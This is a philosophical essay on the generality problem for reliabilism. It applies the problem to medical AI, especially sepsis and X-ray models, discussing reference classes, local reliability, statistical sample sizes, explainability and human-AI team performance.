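*The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman 1998) gives the best-known statement of this difficulty. A woman called Smith, who knows trees well, looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple, and comes to believe that there is a maple near the house. The process that produces her belief happens only once, but it belongs to many types, each with its own success rate. It is a case of seeing, of recognising a tree by the shape of its leaves, and of identifying a tree behind a solid object, in this case the window. Seeing is fairly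 reliable and recognising maples by their leaves is more so, but people are usually bad at identifying trees behind solid objects.

The generality problem is to find a rule that picks out the type of process whose reliability matters. Conee and Feldman require the rule to be principled and to give sensible verdicts about which beliefs are justified. It must also stay true to reliabilism, so it can't just sort beliefs into those with good evidence and those without. They compare a theory that lacks such a rule to the claim that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, which is empty if people decide only after the race which horses were suitable. A supplier who calls a hospital a suitable setting only once the model has done well there makes the same empty claim. Conee and Feldman looked for a rule in common sense, in science and in the context of each judgement, and they call the prospects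 of finding one "worse than bleak".

A rule can fail by selecting a type that is too narrow or too broad. Kampa's *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem* uses Richard Feldman's names for these two failures. The single-case problem arises when a type has only one member, such as believing this alert about this patient at three o'clock this morning. Such a type is either 100% or 0% reliable, depending on whether the belief is true. The no-distinction problem arises when a type groups together beliefs that plainly differ in quality. For example, "believing a computer" covers believing both a well-tested sepsis model and a horoscope app.

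"This model" and "this model here" lie between these extremes, and neither is obviously wrong. The doctor's thinking doesn't determine which group of cases to use either, since a doctor who glances at a screen and believes an alert may have no particular group in mind.

### The same problem in statistics

This question is closely related to the reference class problem, which statisticians have long known. The problem arises whenever someone applies a figure from a group to an individual who belongs to many groups. Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, illustrates it with an American court case. In December 1991, the authorities at New York's Kennedy Airport caught Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian citizen, with 427.7 grams of heroin. Shonubi had made at least seven earlier smuggling trips, and his sentence depended on the total amount of heroin he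 had carried on all eight.

The trial court first estimated the total by multiplying 427.7 grams by eight, treating Shonubi as a group of one. That judgment was overturned for lack of "specific evidence". The next estimate used 117 Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport between Shonubi's first and last trips. But Shonubi also belonged to the groups of all smugglers, all airline passengers and, because of his day job, toll collectors on the George Washington Bridge. Each group would have given a different total.

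In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest group for which reliable statistics exist. There may be no single narrowest group, however. If the only good data are on men who weigh over 80 kilograms and on men with dark hair, neither group is narrower than the other. Wesley Salmon later suggested dividing a group by every feature that changes the answer and no others. Under both proposals, each further feature makes the group more like the individual but leaves fewer people in it.

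Buchholz argues that deep neural networks can sometimes avoid this trade-off. A network that analyses X-rays uses thousands of pixel values, so in effect it assigns each image to a very narrow group. According to classical statistics, a model with so many inputs and relatively few examples should overfit. Large networks often don't, apparently because the usual training method tends to produce simple solutions that give little weight to unhelpful inputs. Buchholz concludes that such a network can find a narrow group defined only by relevant features.

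This plausibly explains how a network makes good predictions about patients from the population it was trained on. But it assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training cases, and a hospital that buys a model from elsewhere has reason to doubt that. A hospital measuring the network's reliability on its own patients also still faces the trade-off, since it may have outcomes for only a few hundred of them.

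### Why not count every possible input?

Conee and Feldman mention a further task that they leave aside. Even after a reliabilist has settled on a type of process, it remains to say which of its possible uses count towards its reliability. The set of cases that count is the range of evaluation. The philosopher Stefan Buijsman uses AI systems to argue that this range has to be fairly small. The argument has three steps:

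1. Over all possible inputs, almost every AI system is unreliable.
2. People are nevertheless sometimes justified in believing an AI system's output.
3. If reliabilism is true, the reliability that justifies them must therefore be reliability over a limited range of inputs.

The first step is easy to support. Most possible images are meaningless static, and an image classifier will usually give them a label anyway. Classifiers can also fail on realistic pictures. Alcorn and colleagues took a vision model that recognised vehicles perfectly in ordinary positions and showed it the same vehicles at other angles. It misclassified 97% of the possible poses, mistaking a motor scooter doing a wheelie for a parachute and an overturned school bus for a snowplough. Newer models may do better on these pictures, but the first step requires only that a model fail on some large set of inputs.

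The argument depends more on the second step, which Buijsman supports mainly by pointing to systems that work well within limits. Simple models, for example, can predict the prices of familiar types of house better than people can, but do worse on unfamiliar types. A reliabilist cannot easily object, because the theory was meant to allow justified belief in the output of any process that works, whether or not the believer can explain it. An opponent of reliabilism could accept all this and conclude that the theory is false, and a sceptic about AI could say that nobody is justified in believing an output without further evidence.

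### Similar outputs and similar inputs

Buijsman limits the range of cases in two ways, one of which is by the content of the belief. If an image classifier labels something a hammer, the relevant cases are those in which it gives that label or should give it, so its record on printers is irrelevant.

This limit makes a large difference to a sepsis alert. In the earlier example of a ward with 100 patients, model A raised 30 alerts, 15 of them correct, and missed five cases of sepsis, so it was right about 80 patients. Among the 35 patients with an alert or a missed case, it was right about 15, or 43%. For the output "no sepsis", the relevant cases are the 70 patients without an alert and the 15 with a false one. The model was right about 65 of these 85, or 76%. A doctor on that ward therefore has better grounds for believing the model when it raises no alert.

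The other limit concerns the input. The relevant cases are those whose inputs are close to the actual one, leaving out implausible changes such as a face with a third eye. Buijsman suggests that a distance measure could make "close" precise, and gives an example from research on explaining automated decisions:

distance = sum over all inputs of |x − x′| ÷ MAD

Here x and x′ are the values of one input in the two cases, and MAD is the median absolute deviation, a measure of how far values of that input typically lie from their median. Suppose the MAD is 12 years for age and 0.4°C for temperature. The distance between a 70-year-old with a temperature of 38.4°C and a 58-year-old with a temperature of 38.0°C is then 1 + 1 = 2. Dividing by the MAD stops an input from dominating the total just because its numbers are large.

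This measure ignores where a patient is treated, which matters in medicine. Two patients with identical records are at a distance of zero even if one is in Michigan and the other in Cleveland. Buijsman intends this, since he wants the range to depend on the inputs and not on where people use the system. But identical records can mean different risks in different hospitals. For example, the risk implied by a missing lactate result depends on when doctors at that hospital usually order the test. Reliability measured over a range that ignores the setting would average over such differences.

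Researchers could fix this by counting the hospital and the date among the inputs, but they would need a way to measure how similar hospitals are, which they still lack.

### Success that is not an accident

Buijsman adds a requirement that the process's success within the range must not be due to luck. His example is software that classifies faces as male or female. In 2018 Buolamwini and Gebru found accuracy of around 99% for white men and as low as about 65% for another group. Developers had trained such systems mostly on the faces of white men, so the high accuracy for that group was not due to luck. Buijsman concludes that a user can be justified in believing the output for a white man's face but not for every face.

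Buijsman leaves a full account of accidental success to later work, and medical models show why one is needed. Training also explains why a chest X-ray network succeeds by recognising which hospital an image came from. In that sense the network's success is no accident, yet it would disappear if the hospital began sending healthier patients for X-rays. If training is enough to make success non-accidental, networks that rely on such shortcuts meet the requirement. If it isn't, Buijsman needs a further condition, perhaps that the success depends on signs of the disease itself.

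### Must a process work everywhere?

Henderson and Horgan (2006), in *Transglobal Reliabilism*, use a far wider range of cases. They hold that a process justifies belief only if it would be reliable across many possible environments, most of them unlike the believer's own. They imagine a region full of barn façades, where every real barn is yellow and no other building is. Fortuna saw her first barn yesterday, and because it was yellow, she now takes every yellow building for a barn. In this region she is always right. Athena has long experience of barns but keeps mistaking the façades for real ones. Henderson and Horgan hold that Athena is justified and Fortuna is not, because Athena's way of recognising barns would work in most places.

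By this standard a sepsis model could hardly ever justify belief, since even a move between hospitals in one network can make it perform no better than chance. The philosopher Peter Graham objects that the standard is too strict for ordinary perception as well. Some birds recognise mates by beak colour, which works where they live but would not work everywhere. Graham thinks Fortuna's method is flawed because it succeeds by luck, and a process that is reliable only locally need not be reliable by luck.

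Buijsman agrees about Fortuna, but Athena's case is harder for him. If the region of façades is large and varied enough to fill the whole range of evaluation, he has to say that her beliefs there are unjustified, though she isn't to blame for them. This sounds harsh in the barn case but reasonable for hospitals. A doctor who learned to rely on a model in one hospital may have done nothing blameworthy by continuing to rely on it in another where it performs badly, but its alerts there are still poor grounds for belief.

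Graham's own proposal, in *Epistemic Entitlement* (2012), lies between these two. On this view, a person is entitled to a belief when the process behind it is working normally and has the function of reliably forming true beliefs. A process has that function if it has persisted partly because it reliably formed true beliefs. Its reliability should be measured in normal circumstances, meaning those in which it acquired the function.

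Buijsman argues that training data, the natural guide to which circumstances are normal for a trained system, often leave out cases that anyone would call normal. For example, a vision system read a stop sign as a sign for a higher speed limit after researchers put a few strips of black and white tape on it. The designers' intentions are no better a guide, because designers may hope for too much or, as with the language model GPT-3, be surprised by how much their system can do.

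Judging by sepsis models, Graham's account seems to work better for some products than for others. The normal circumstances for version 1 would be those of the three health systems whose records Epic used, and most hospitals fall outside them. Hospitals can tune version 2 on their own patients, so its normal circumstances are much closer to those in which doctors read its alerts. But tuning did not make it equally reliable everywhere, so a hospital that knows its circumstances are normal in this sense still doesn't know how often the alerts are correct.

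### Could a narrower process do the same work?

A reliabilist could define the process more narrowly instead of limiting the range of cases. "Believing this model's alerts in Michigan in winter" might be its own type of process, and its reliability could then be measured over all its uses. In practice, a hospital would examine the same patients either way. The philosophical question is whether any principled rule picks out types like this one.

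James Beebe proposed a statistical rule in 2004, which Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, set out and criticise. Beebe starts with processes that solve the same problem by the same procedure in the same kind of mind. A factor F is relevant to a type T if it changes the probability of a true belief:

P(true | T and F) ≠ P(true | T)

The rule is to divide the type by every relevant factor, then use the broadest type that contains the belief and cannot be divided further. For example, emergency department and intensive care alerts are different types if the former are correct more often, but Wednesday and Thursday alerts need not be separated if they are correct equally often.

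Dutant and Olsson show that the division continues past the point Beebe intended, until every subtype is either 100% or 0% reliable. The alerts that happen to be correct form a subtype that is 100% reliable, so no factor can divide it further, and the remaining alerts form one that is 0% reliable. Every true belief then comes from a perfectly reliable process and every false one from a perfectly unreliable process, so no false belief could be justified, although reliabilism was supposed to allow justified false beliefs. Banning factors that mention correctness doesn't help much, because "alerts about patients whose organs are failing because of an infection" picks out nearly the same cases without mentioning it.

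Kampa tries to save the rule by allowing a division only if the narrower type differs in the problem solved, the procedure used or the kind of system that carries it out. If a process has produced three true beliefs and two false ones, and they do not differ in any of these ways, all five belong to one type that is 60% reliable. Date, time and location generally do not count as differences. This stops the collapse, but for a medical model it excludes the factors that most need attention. Kampa does let the environment matter through the inputs a system receives, which would capture a hospital with older patients but not one where patients with the same recorded inputs have a different risk.

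Buijsman rejects narrower types for a different reason. Most accounts classify processes by what happens in the believer's mind, and a doctor who sees only an alert reasons in the same way whether or not the patient resembles those in the training data. For example, *Algorithm and Parameters*, by the philosopher Jack Lyons, defines a process by the mental procedure a person follows and the psychological variables that systematically affect it, such as attention.

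Suppose a birdwatcher uses one method for every species and is, without knowing it, much better at identifying some than others. Lyons accepts the uncomfortable consequence that all of the birdwatcher's identifications can be equally justified. He argues that a bad method doesn't justify beliefs even in the cases where it succeeds, and gives the example of someone who multiplies numbers by adding them. This person will always get 2 × 2 right, but nobody would call their belief that the answer is 4 justified.

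Buijsman replies that the range must have a reasonable minimum size, and that people must choose it without looking at where the process succeeds. Adding gives the right product for only one of the nine pairs of numbers from 1 to 3, and one of the 100 pairs from 1 to 10, so any range wider than the single problem shows that the method is unreliable. The second condition is useful for hospitals too. Someone who searches test results for a group in which a model did well, then declares it reliable for that group, has chosen the range by its success.

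Lyons and Buijsman may disagree less about hospitals than the multiplication example suggests. Lyons says that a full theory must classify environments as well as processes, but he leaves that task aside. He could therefore say that the doctor in Michigan and the doctor in Cleveland use the same process in different environments, with different reliability. They do disagree about the birdwatcher case, because there the environment is the same. If a sepsis model detects infections that patients bring with them better than infections that start in hospital, Lyons would treat alerts about both as equally justified, as long as the doctor handles them in the same way, but Buijsman would not. Buijsman's answer is more useful to a doctor deciding what to believe about one patient, if someone has measured the difference.

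### Which period counts?

Buijsman acknowledges that a system can stop being reliable, but he does not say which period belongs in the range. Frise (2017), in *The reliability problem for reliabilism*, calls this the temporality problem. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs a year, and 90% are correct in each of the first four years but only 40% in the fifth. The model has been right 80% of the time over its whole history, but wrong more often than right in the latest year.

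Frise considers five ways to choose the period and finds that each gives implausible results. Some count future outputs, so whether a doctor is justified today could depend on a software update next year. Tolly (2019), in *Does reliabilism have a temporality problem?*, answers that reliabilists can adopt principled and reasonable time limits, and that the problem gives no new reason to reject their theory. For a system that drifts, a recent period seems the best choice, because the whole history would have counted in favour of the model above throughout its bad year.

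*The Temporal Generality Problem* (Weatherson, 2012) describes another difficulty involving time, which would exist even if nothing drifted. Processes that end at the same moment can differ in length, and a short one may be reliable when a longer one is not. Someone who travels from Michigan to a friend's apartment in New York completes both the walk from the subway and the whole trip with the same last step. The walk may be reliable and the whole trip unreliable, if the traveller tends to miss flights. Likewise, a doctor's belief in an alert ends both a short process that began with a glance at the screen and a longer one that began when a nurse recorded the patient's temperature. Reading the screen correctly is easy, but the longer process can also fail because of problems with the record or the model.

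In Weatherson's main example, a person reads a device's output, believes it, and concludes that the device was accurate this time. If the device is reliable, each step looks reliable, but the whole procedure checks the device only against its own output. There is a similar danger in real testing, where doctors might record sepsis because of an alert and the hospital might then count that alert as correct.

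### What a narrower range costs

Goldman does not require a believer to know how reliable a process is, so on his view the right range of cases could be very narrow even if nobody had measured reliability within it. But a hospital, like anyone who accepts Durán's computational reliabilism, has to give reasons for relying on a model, and those reasons become weaker as the range narrows.

Suppose a hospital tests a model on 1,345 patients with sepsis, the number in the Michigan part of the study of version 2, and the model catches 60% of them. The 95% margin of error for a sensitivity p measured on n cases is approximately

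1.96 × √[p(1 − p) ÷ n]

The table shows the result if the hospital looks at smaller groups and finds the same sensitivity in each.

| Group | Sepsis cases | 95% range for the sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All patients in the test | 1,345 | 57–63% |
| A quarter of them | 336 | 55–65% |
| One in thirty | 45 | 46–74% |

The margin grows from about 3 percentage points to about 14. Groups shrink quickly as features are added. Five yes-or-no features that each halve the group would reduce 1,345 cases to about 42. "Over 65, with cancer, on a surgical ward, this winter" already uses four features, and some would remove far more than half the cases.

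A narrower group can therefore be a worse guide, even when it resembles the patient more closely. With 45 cases, the typical error from chance (the standard error) is about 7 percentage points. If the model's true sensitivity in the small group differs from its overall sensitivity by less than that, the overall figure will on average be closer to the group's true sensitivity than the figure measured from the 45 cases. If the true difference is 20 points, as it might be for children when a model was built on adults, the 45 cases are the better guide despite their wide margin of error.

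The hospital can't tell which situation it is in just by looking at its results. If it divided its 1,345 cases into 30 groups of about 45, and the model's true sensitivity were exactly 60% in every group, chance alone would typically produce one group with a measured sensitivity of about 75% and another of about 45%. Someone who saw only those two groups might invent a medical explanation for a difference that was due to chance.

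Statisticians usually take a weighted average of the small group's result and the overall one, rather than choosing between them. A small hospital can combine its own test with results from elsewhere in the same way. The right weights depend partly on how much the model's reliability really varies between groups. To estimate that variation, the hospital has to compare many groups that each have enough cases to measure reliability.

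## What can computational reliabilism justify if reliability is local?

According to computational reliabilism, a doctor is justified in believing an output if a reliable system produced it. If a sepsis model is reliable in one hospital but not in another, a doctor in each can read the same score for patients with identical records, but only the doctor in the first hospital is justified in believing it. Reliabilists can accept this, because they have always held that justification depends partly on facts the believer may not know. But a hospital also has to decide what its evidence supports, and most of that evidence usually comes from elsewhere.

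### What the view already allows for

On Durán's account, reliability indicators come in degrees, their weight depends on the context, and an indicator that once had a lot of weight can lose it. He therefore never treated reliability as a permanent property of a program. His technical indicators include "tolerance to domain change", which for a medical model means continuing to work when the patients or the hospital change.

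Researchers can measure this tolerance by testing a model in several places. The performance of version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model varied so much between nine hospitals in one network that the model's tolerance was poor. A tenth hospital would have had reason to doubt the model's reliability there even before testing it.

Durán also counts changes of environment as a source of error. He takes three classes of error from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A program can miscalculate, its method can be wrong for the task, or its environment can change so that it stops working. His example of the last is a program that recognises faces partly by the curve of the mouth and fails when people start wearing masks.

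### Rare but serious errors

This classification is part of Durán's reply to Paul Humphreys, who argues that one egregious error can stop people calling an algorithm reliable. Suppose a forensic program has an excellent record of identifying suspects and then identifies an innocent person. The error hardly changes the program's success rate, but Humphreys thinks it removes the justification for relying on it. Durán agrees that such errors matter, but argues that every algorithm will make some errors, so giving up on an algorithm after a single serious one may do more harm than good. He thinks the right response depends on why the error happened.

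If a random fault, such as a one-off miscalculation, caused the error, Durán calls it "epistemic bad luck" and still judges the program reliable. To check whether the error was random, people can run the program again under similar conditions. If the same error recurs, it is probably systematic. This test has limited use for most medical prediction models, because a fixed model gives the same score whenever it receives the same record. It is more informative for language models, whose answers can vary.

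Durán traces systematic errors to faults in the evidence that led people to call the system reliable:

- **The evidence holds only under certain conditions.** Tests on uncovered faces do not show that a program can recognise people in masks. Users should suspend their judgement of its reliability until the old conditions return or developers extend the program.
- **The evidence is of the wrong kind.** High accuracy at sorting photographs could not show that Wu and Zhang's network detected criminals. Anyone who has a better indicator available must use it instead.
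- **Some evidence is missing.** NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a patient called Kathryn because her pets' prescriptions were under her name. Durán relies on doctors and scientists to discover such gaps through debate, and to cross-check outputs in critical cases.

His most dramatic example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Engineers had reused navigation software from Ariane 4 without adequately checking it against the new rocket's different flight path. The software tried to convert a number representing horizontal velocity into a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. On Ariane 5 the number was too large, and the resulting error sent the rocket off course.

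Durán treats the Ariane 5 software failure as a statistically insignificant error, because the software had worked on Ariane 4 and in the tests for Ariane 5. But it failed on Ariane 5's first flight, and would probably have failed again on the same flight path. The error was rare only if the Ariane 4 flights count, so the case is a better example of local reliability than of a rare error in a reliable system. A hospital makes the same mistake if it relies on a model's long record elsewhere and dismisses its own first bad result as an exception.

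The example also shows that the advice to suspend judgement when conditions change is useful only once somebody knows that the conditions are different. Anyone can see a mask, but a hospital may not notice that its doctors order lactate tests for different reasons from the doctors whose records trained the model.

### Which evidence carries over to a new hospital?

Critics could object that indicators gathered where developers built a system may say nothing about the place where doctors use it. This is largely true of performance figures. Suppose a model is right about a share p̂ of N test patients, and its true accuracy among patients of that kind is p. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the two differ by ε or more:

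P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²)

With 1,000 test patients, the chance that the estimate is off by 5 percentage points or more is at most 1.3%. As Grote and colleagues explain, guarantees like this require that developers did not use the test patients to choose the model, and that later patients come from the same distribution. Testing more patients in Boston makes the estimate for Boston more precise, but the inequality gives no guarantee about how the system performs in Rotterdam.

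Other indicators carry over better, though each leaves something for the new hospital to check.

| Evidence from elsewhere | What it still supports | What the new hospital must check |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the code | The program calculates correctly on the kinds of input tested | Whether its own records supply such inputs |
| Medical knowledge used in the design | The model uses signs that really are connected with the disease | Whether its staff define and record those signs in the same way |
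| Results from many varied hospitals | A forecast, with a range | Where in that range it falls |
| Calibration and alert figures from one hospital | The model can work somewhere | The same figures for its own patients |
| Experts' experience of using the system | Known faults and sensible precautions | Whether its own staff know about them |

Even code that has passed its tests needs a local check, as the Ariane 5 failure shows. A sepsis model that expects lactate in millimoles per litre may run normally on values in milligrams per decilitre, which are about nine times as large. Its predictions would then be wrong even though the program made no arithmetic mistakes.

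Medical concepts can cause similar problems. Durán writes that programmers can "fossilize" a concept by coding one version of it, which the program then applies to everyone. His example is health. Some communities define health partly by their own values, and might regard a person who has had a blood transfusion as unhealthy. Hospitals face the same problem with competing definitions of sepsis.

So computational reliabilism survives the objection, but some indicators of reliability stop applying when a system moves to a new setting. A supplier could exploit the lack of a rule for weighing indicators by presenting a long list with no local ones. For a hospital's own patients, a large and well-run local test should outweigh such a list. A bad local result is no less likely to be right even if the model is well built and has many satisfied users elsewhere.

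### Does the view assume a well-run hospital?

Some indicators, such as a history of successful use or the trust of experts, depend on people. Grote and colleagues object that these indicators presuppose an "epistemically well-ordered environment", in which people already have sound standards for using and judging a system. New AI systems tend to disrupt such standards. For example, people disagree about how much judges should rely on computed risk estimates. If experts don't know how far to trust a new kind of system, their trust is poor evidence of its reliability. Computational reliabilism may then presuppose the understanding it was meant to provide.

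The objection is more serious if reliability is local, because hospitals differ both in their patients and in how well they supervise their models. Some do not know whether anyone has tested their models for accuracy. A lack of complaints at such a hospital is not a history of success, because perhaps nobody was looking for failures. Durán's remedy for missing indicators has the same weakness, since debate and cross-checking could have corrected the error about Kathryn only if the doctors had been willing to question the score.

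A reliabilist can reply that some evidence does not depend on settled standards for AI. Once a hospital has chosen a definition of sepsis, it can count how many high-scoring patients developed it, whatever its doctors think of the model. The debate over baricitinib suggests that a community can judge a new system's suggestion by older standards. Medical researchers already knew how to assess a drug's benefits and risks, so they did not first need to agree on how to assess BenevolentAI.

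This answers the charge of circularity, but it requires somebody in the hospital to collect outcomes and have the authority to change or switch off the model. If nobody does, the model may still be reliable, but the hospital has little basis for saying so.

### Must a doctor know that the patient is within the reliable range?

Suppose a hospital has found a model reliable for adults who arrive through its emergency department. A doctor then sees a score for an adult transferred from another hospital, whose record is half missing. The test supports the score only if this patient is sufficiently like the patients tested, so the doctor seems to need a reason to think the patient is. This looks like the kind of demand that computational reliabilism was meant to avoid. Alvarado (2024) writes in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* that people use the view to answer or get around the problems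 that opacity raises.

Externalists hold that justification can depend on facts the believer does not know. A strict externalist can therefore reject the demand. On this view, the doctor is justified in believing the score if and only if the transferred patient is within the model's reliable range. Durán's current definition fits this view, because it requires only that a reliable system generated the output. The view also avoids a regress in which the doctor needs a reason, then a reason to trust that reason, and so on. But it doesn't help a hospital find out where the range ends.

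Durán and Formanek want a process to be reliable, but they also want reasons for thinking that it is. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, therefore call computational reliabilism a hybrid. A justified belief must come from a process that is in fact reliable, and a responsible person must also be able to defend the claim that it is. They think the second requirement makes sense only if the theory is meant to guide action.

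They also argue that the process includes the person who reads the output. In their example, a rescue robot from the German research project KIARA can map radiation in a building before the police go in. The map currently covers radiation from solid objects. An officer who doesn't know this might take a clear map as proof that a contaminated laboratory is safe. An officer who knows it will not, so only that officer has a reliable way of forming beliefs from the same map.

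If Schmidt and Blatt are right, reliability is local partly because of the staff. Version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model gives unreliable scores in the first hour unless the hospital has a blood count result. Nurses who know this will form more accurate beliefs from its scores than nurses who don't, even if their hospitals have identical patients, and a silent test cannot measure this difference.

Schmidt and Blatt add that the required level of reliability rises with the stakes. They use a well-known example of a driver who remembers that the bank opens on Saturdays and plans to deposit a cheque then. If a late deposit would mean a small fine, most people would say the driver knows the bank will be open, but if a late deposit would be disastrous, they might say the driver should check first. Philosophers disagree about whether the stakes affect what the driver knows or only what the driver should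 do. On either view, a hospital needs better evidence before doctors withhold treatment because of a model's score than before a nurse looks at a patient because of it.

Few doctors and even fewer patients can assess all this themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it. Developers would give the certifiers a "construction model", which lists the system's main parts, the design choices, the problems the developers expect in particular uses and what they have done about them. Schmidt and Blatt accept that this requires some transparency. A certificate would have the same limits as the tests it is based on, though the construction model could help a hospital decide what to test locally.

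Durán and Jongsma (2021) make a more modest demand of doctors in *Response to our reviewers*. Doctors should at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and to understand the input data and its quality, but they need not be programmers. This fits the case of the transferred patient, where the doctor needs to notice that half the record is missing but does not need to know how the model weighs each input. Other departures from the reliable range, such as a change in average risk, become visible only across many patients, so the hospital has to look for them.

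If reliability is local, computational reliabilists do have to ask for reasons after all, but mostly reasons about the patient and the setting. They can still avoid requiring people to follow the algorithm's calculations, as they intended.

### Does it help to know how a model works?

Theunissen and Browning (2022) describe a debate about whether medical AI needs to be explainable. One side wants an explanation of each decision, and the other thinks high accuracy and reliability are enough. If reliability is local, another reason to want explanations is that they might show in advance where a system will fail, as with the model that relied on the early symptoms of COVID-19.

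In *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, Vandenburgh (2023) argues that a reliable model is trustworthy only if it is also robust and relies on the right features. The main example is a network that detects COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Its training images of infected patients came from one collection and those of uninfected patients from another. The network learned to tell the collections apart, partly by the space above the patient's shoulders. Vandenburgh thinks a hospital should not rely on this network even if it is usually right, because trusting an output requires being in a position to know that it is correct.

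A belief can be justified and true without being knowledge. If a clock has stopped at 8:14 and someone looks at it at 8:14, that person has a true belief about the time but does not know the time. Vandenburgh explains this with the safety condition, which says that a person knows something only if the belief could not easily have been false, meaning that it is true in every situation close to the actual one in which the person would form the same belief. The belief about the time fails this condition because a minute later the clock would have given the same reading and been wrong.

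The same condition applies to X-rays. DeGrave and colleagues combined images of healthy lungs with background features from the X-rays of COVID-19 patients, and the network did worse on the resulting images. This suggests that some of its correct answers could easily have been wrong.

The condition also covers local failures. Suppose a network cannot distinguish SARS from COVID-19. Vandenburgh argues that in a hospital with many SARS patients, even the network's correct diagnoses of COVID-19 do not give doctors knowledge, because each correctly diagnosed patient could easily have been someone with SARS.

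A reliabilist can reply that an ordinary local test would find this fault. Suppose the network flags 90% of patients with COVID-19 or SARS and nobody else. In a hospital with 100 COVID-19 patients and no SARS patients, it flags 90 people, all correctly, so its positive predictive value is 100%. In a hospital with 100 COVID-19 patients and 50 SARS patients, it flags 135 people, 45 of them wrongly, so the value is 67%. The second hospital could find the fault just by checking its alerts.

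Local tests help less with failures that have not happened yet. If a shortcut works for every current patient, the network will pass any test on those patients but fail when technicians start positioning people differently. Researchers can test for this in advance with altered images, but they need to know what to alter. DeGrave and colleagues knew because explanation tools had shown that the network was responding to the background.

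Explanations can also raise false alarms. In an example from Vandenburgh, x and y are each 0 or 1, and a model has to say whether x is 1. It calculates

z = x + 0.3xy

and answers yes if z is greater than 0.5. When both inputs are 1, an explanation tool could reasonably report that y contributed to the result, although y has nothing to do with the question. But z is 0 whenever x is 0, and at least 1 whenever x is 1, so the model is always right and y never changes its answer. Grote and colleagues add that leading explanation tools can be plain wrong, disagree with one another or fall victim to deliberate manipulation.

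An explanation is therefore most useful for deciding what to test, especially before a planned change in equipment or care. A hospital should not reject a model that has done well in varied tests merely because its explanation looks odd, or accept an untested model merely because its explanation looks sensible.

Vandenburgh's standard of knowledge is also hard to apply to risk models. At a threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases, four in five of version 2's alerts at MetroHealth are false. An alert therefore doesn't let a nurse know that a patient has sepsis, but the nurse is still right to check the patient. The nurse might know that about one in five patients with an alert has sepsis. That belief is safe only if the share of correct alerts is unlikely to change without anyone noticing, which again depends on local testing.

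### How far does the comparison with drugs go?

The comparison between medical AI and drugs suggests another way to decide where a system is reliable. In *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, Ratti and Zuchowski treat drug development as a source of methods, but reject the simple argument that randomised trials must work for opaque algorithms because they work for drugs.

Ratti and Zuchowski start from Kimmelman and London's point that "drugs alone are not therapeutic agents". A molecule becomes a treatment only when researchers have also worked out the dose, the timing, which patients should receive it and what else those patients can safely take. Ratti and Zuchowski distinguish a drug's reliability under these conditions from the reliability of using it somewhere new. Before prescribing it, a doctor judges whether the patient's circumstances are similar enough to those in which it worked.

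They propose a similar package of information for an AI system, which they call a "learning ensemble". It covers the intended users, the hardware and software, the origin and quality of the data, how developers measured performance, and how they balanced missed cases against false alarms. It also includes the system's purpose, because evidence that a program can inform doctors' decisions doesn't show that it can make those decisions itself.

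This would give a hospital a much better basis for comparison than a single accuracy figure. However, Ratti and Zuchowski go too far when they say people can safely infer that a system will be reliable in a new place if the conditions there are within the specified boundaries. Nobody has a complete list of the conditions that matter, and the intensive care model from Amsterdam did worse even at the similar hospital in Leiden. Unlike a drug, which acts on patients' bodies, a model works from records, and two hospitals can record the same patient differently.

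Randomised trials are still valuable because they can show what happens when staff use a system. Ratti and Zuchowski describe one by Lång and colleagues, which assigned 80,033 women in a breast screening programme to have their scans read either by two human readers or by human readers supported by AI. Early results showed similar rates of cancer detection and much less work for the readers. But even a trial of this size does not show how the system would perform on other mammography machines. In Scotland, a software upgrade sharply changed another system's recall rate.

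### Can a doctor and a model be reliable together?

If doctors' use of a model affects its reliability, a hospital could assess the doctor and the model as one process. Ferrario and colleagues propose this in their 2026 paper. A human–AI team achieves what researchers call complementarity when it makes fewer errors than either member would alone:

team's error rate < the lower of the human's and the AI's error rates

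Suppose radiologists working alone misread 130 of 1,000 scans and a program misreads 150, but radiologists using the program misread 100. The team has achieved complementarity, probably because the radiologists and the program each correct some of the other's mistakes. Ferrario and colleagues argue that a history of such results is a reliability indicator, which can help a patient or regulator decide whether to accept the team's conclusions.

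They describe this evidence as "evidential rather than constitutive", meaning that it supports a claim of reliability but does not amount to reliability. A team can be reliable without complementarity. If the program never made a mistake, a doctor who always followed it would always be right, but the team could not do better than the program alone. A team can also achieve complementarity and still be unreliable, as when the doctor is wrong 45% of the time, the program 43% and the team 40%. And a team with a good overall result can still do worse than the doctor alone for one group of patients.

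Complementarity is also uncommon in the tasks that matter most here. Ferrario and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of more than 100 studies by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. Human-AI teams often did better than people working alone, but on average they did not beat the better of the human and the AI. Compared with that better member, teams did worse on average in prediction tasks and better in creative ones, such as producing images or text.

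A team's record may be even more local than a model's, because it depends on the doctors and how they work as well as on the patients. Suppose the same program misreads 250 of 1,000 scans at a second hospital, where radiologists alone again misread 130. If these radiologists follow the program as readily as their colleagues at the first hospital do, the team might misread 160, and patients would be better off without the program. An update to the program or a change of staff could have the same effect within one hospital. Ferrario and colleagues therefore give the record most weight when the gain is substantial, persists through such changes and does not take too much of the staff's time or effort.

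To measure the gain, a hospital needs to compare its doctors' error rates with and without the program. It would need about 1,800 scans read without the program and another 1,800 read with it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 13% to 10%. A large hospital could collect these in an ordinary trial, but a small one may have to rely on a team's record from elsewhere, even though its own doctors were not part of that team.
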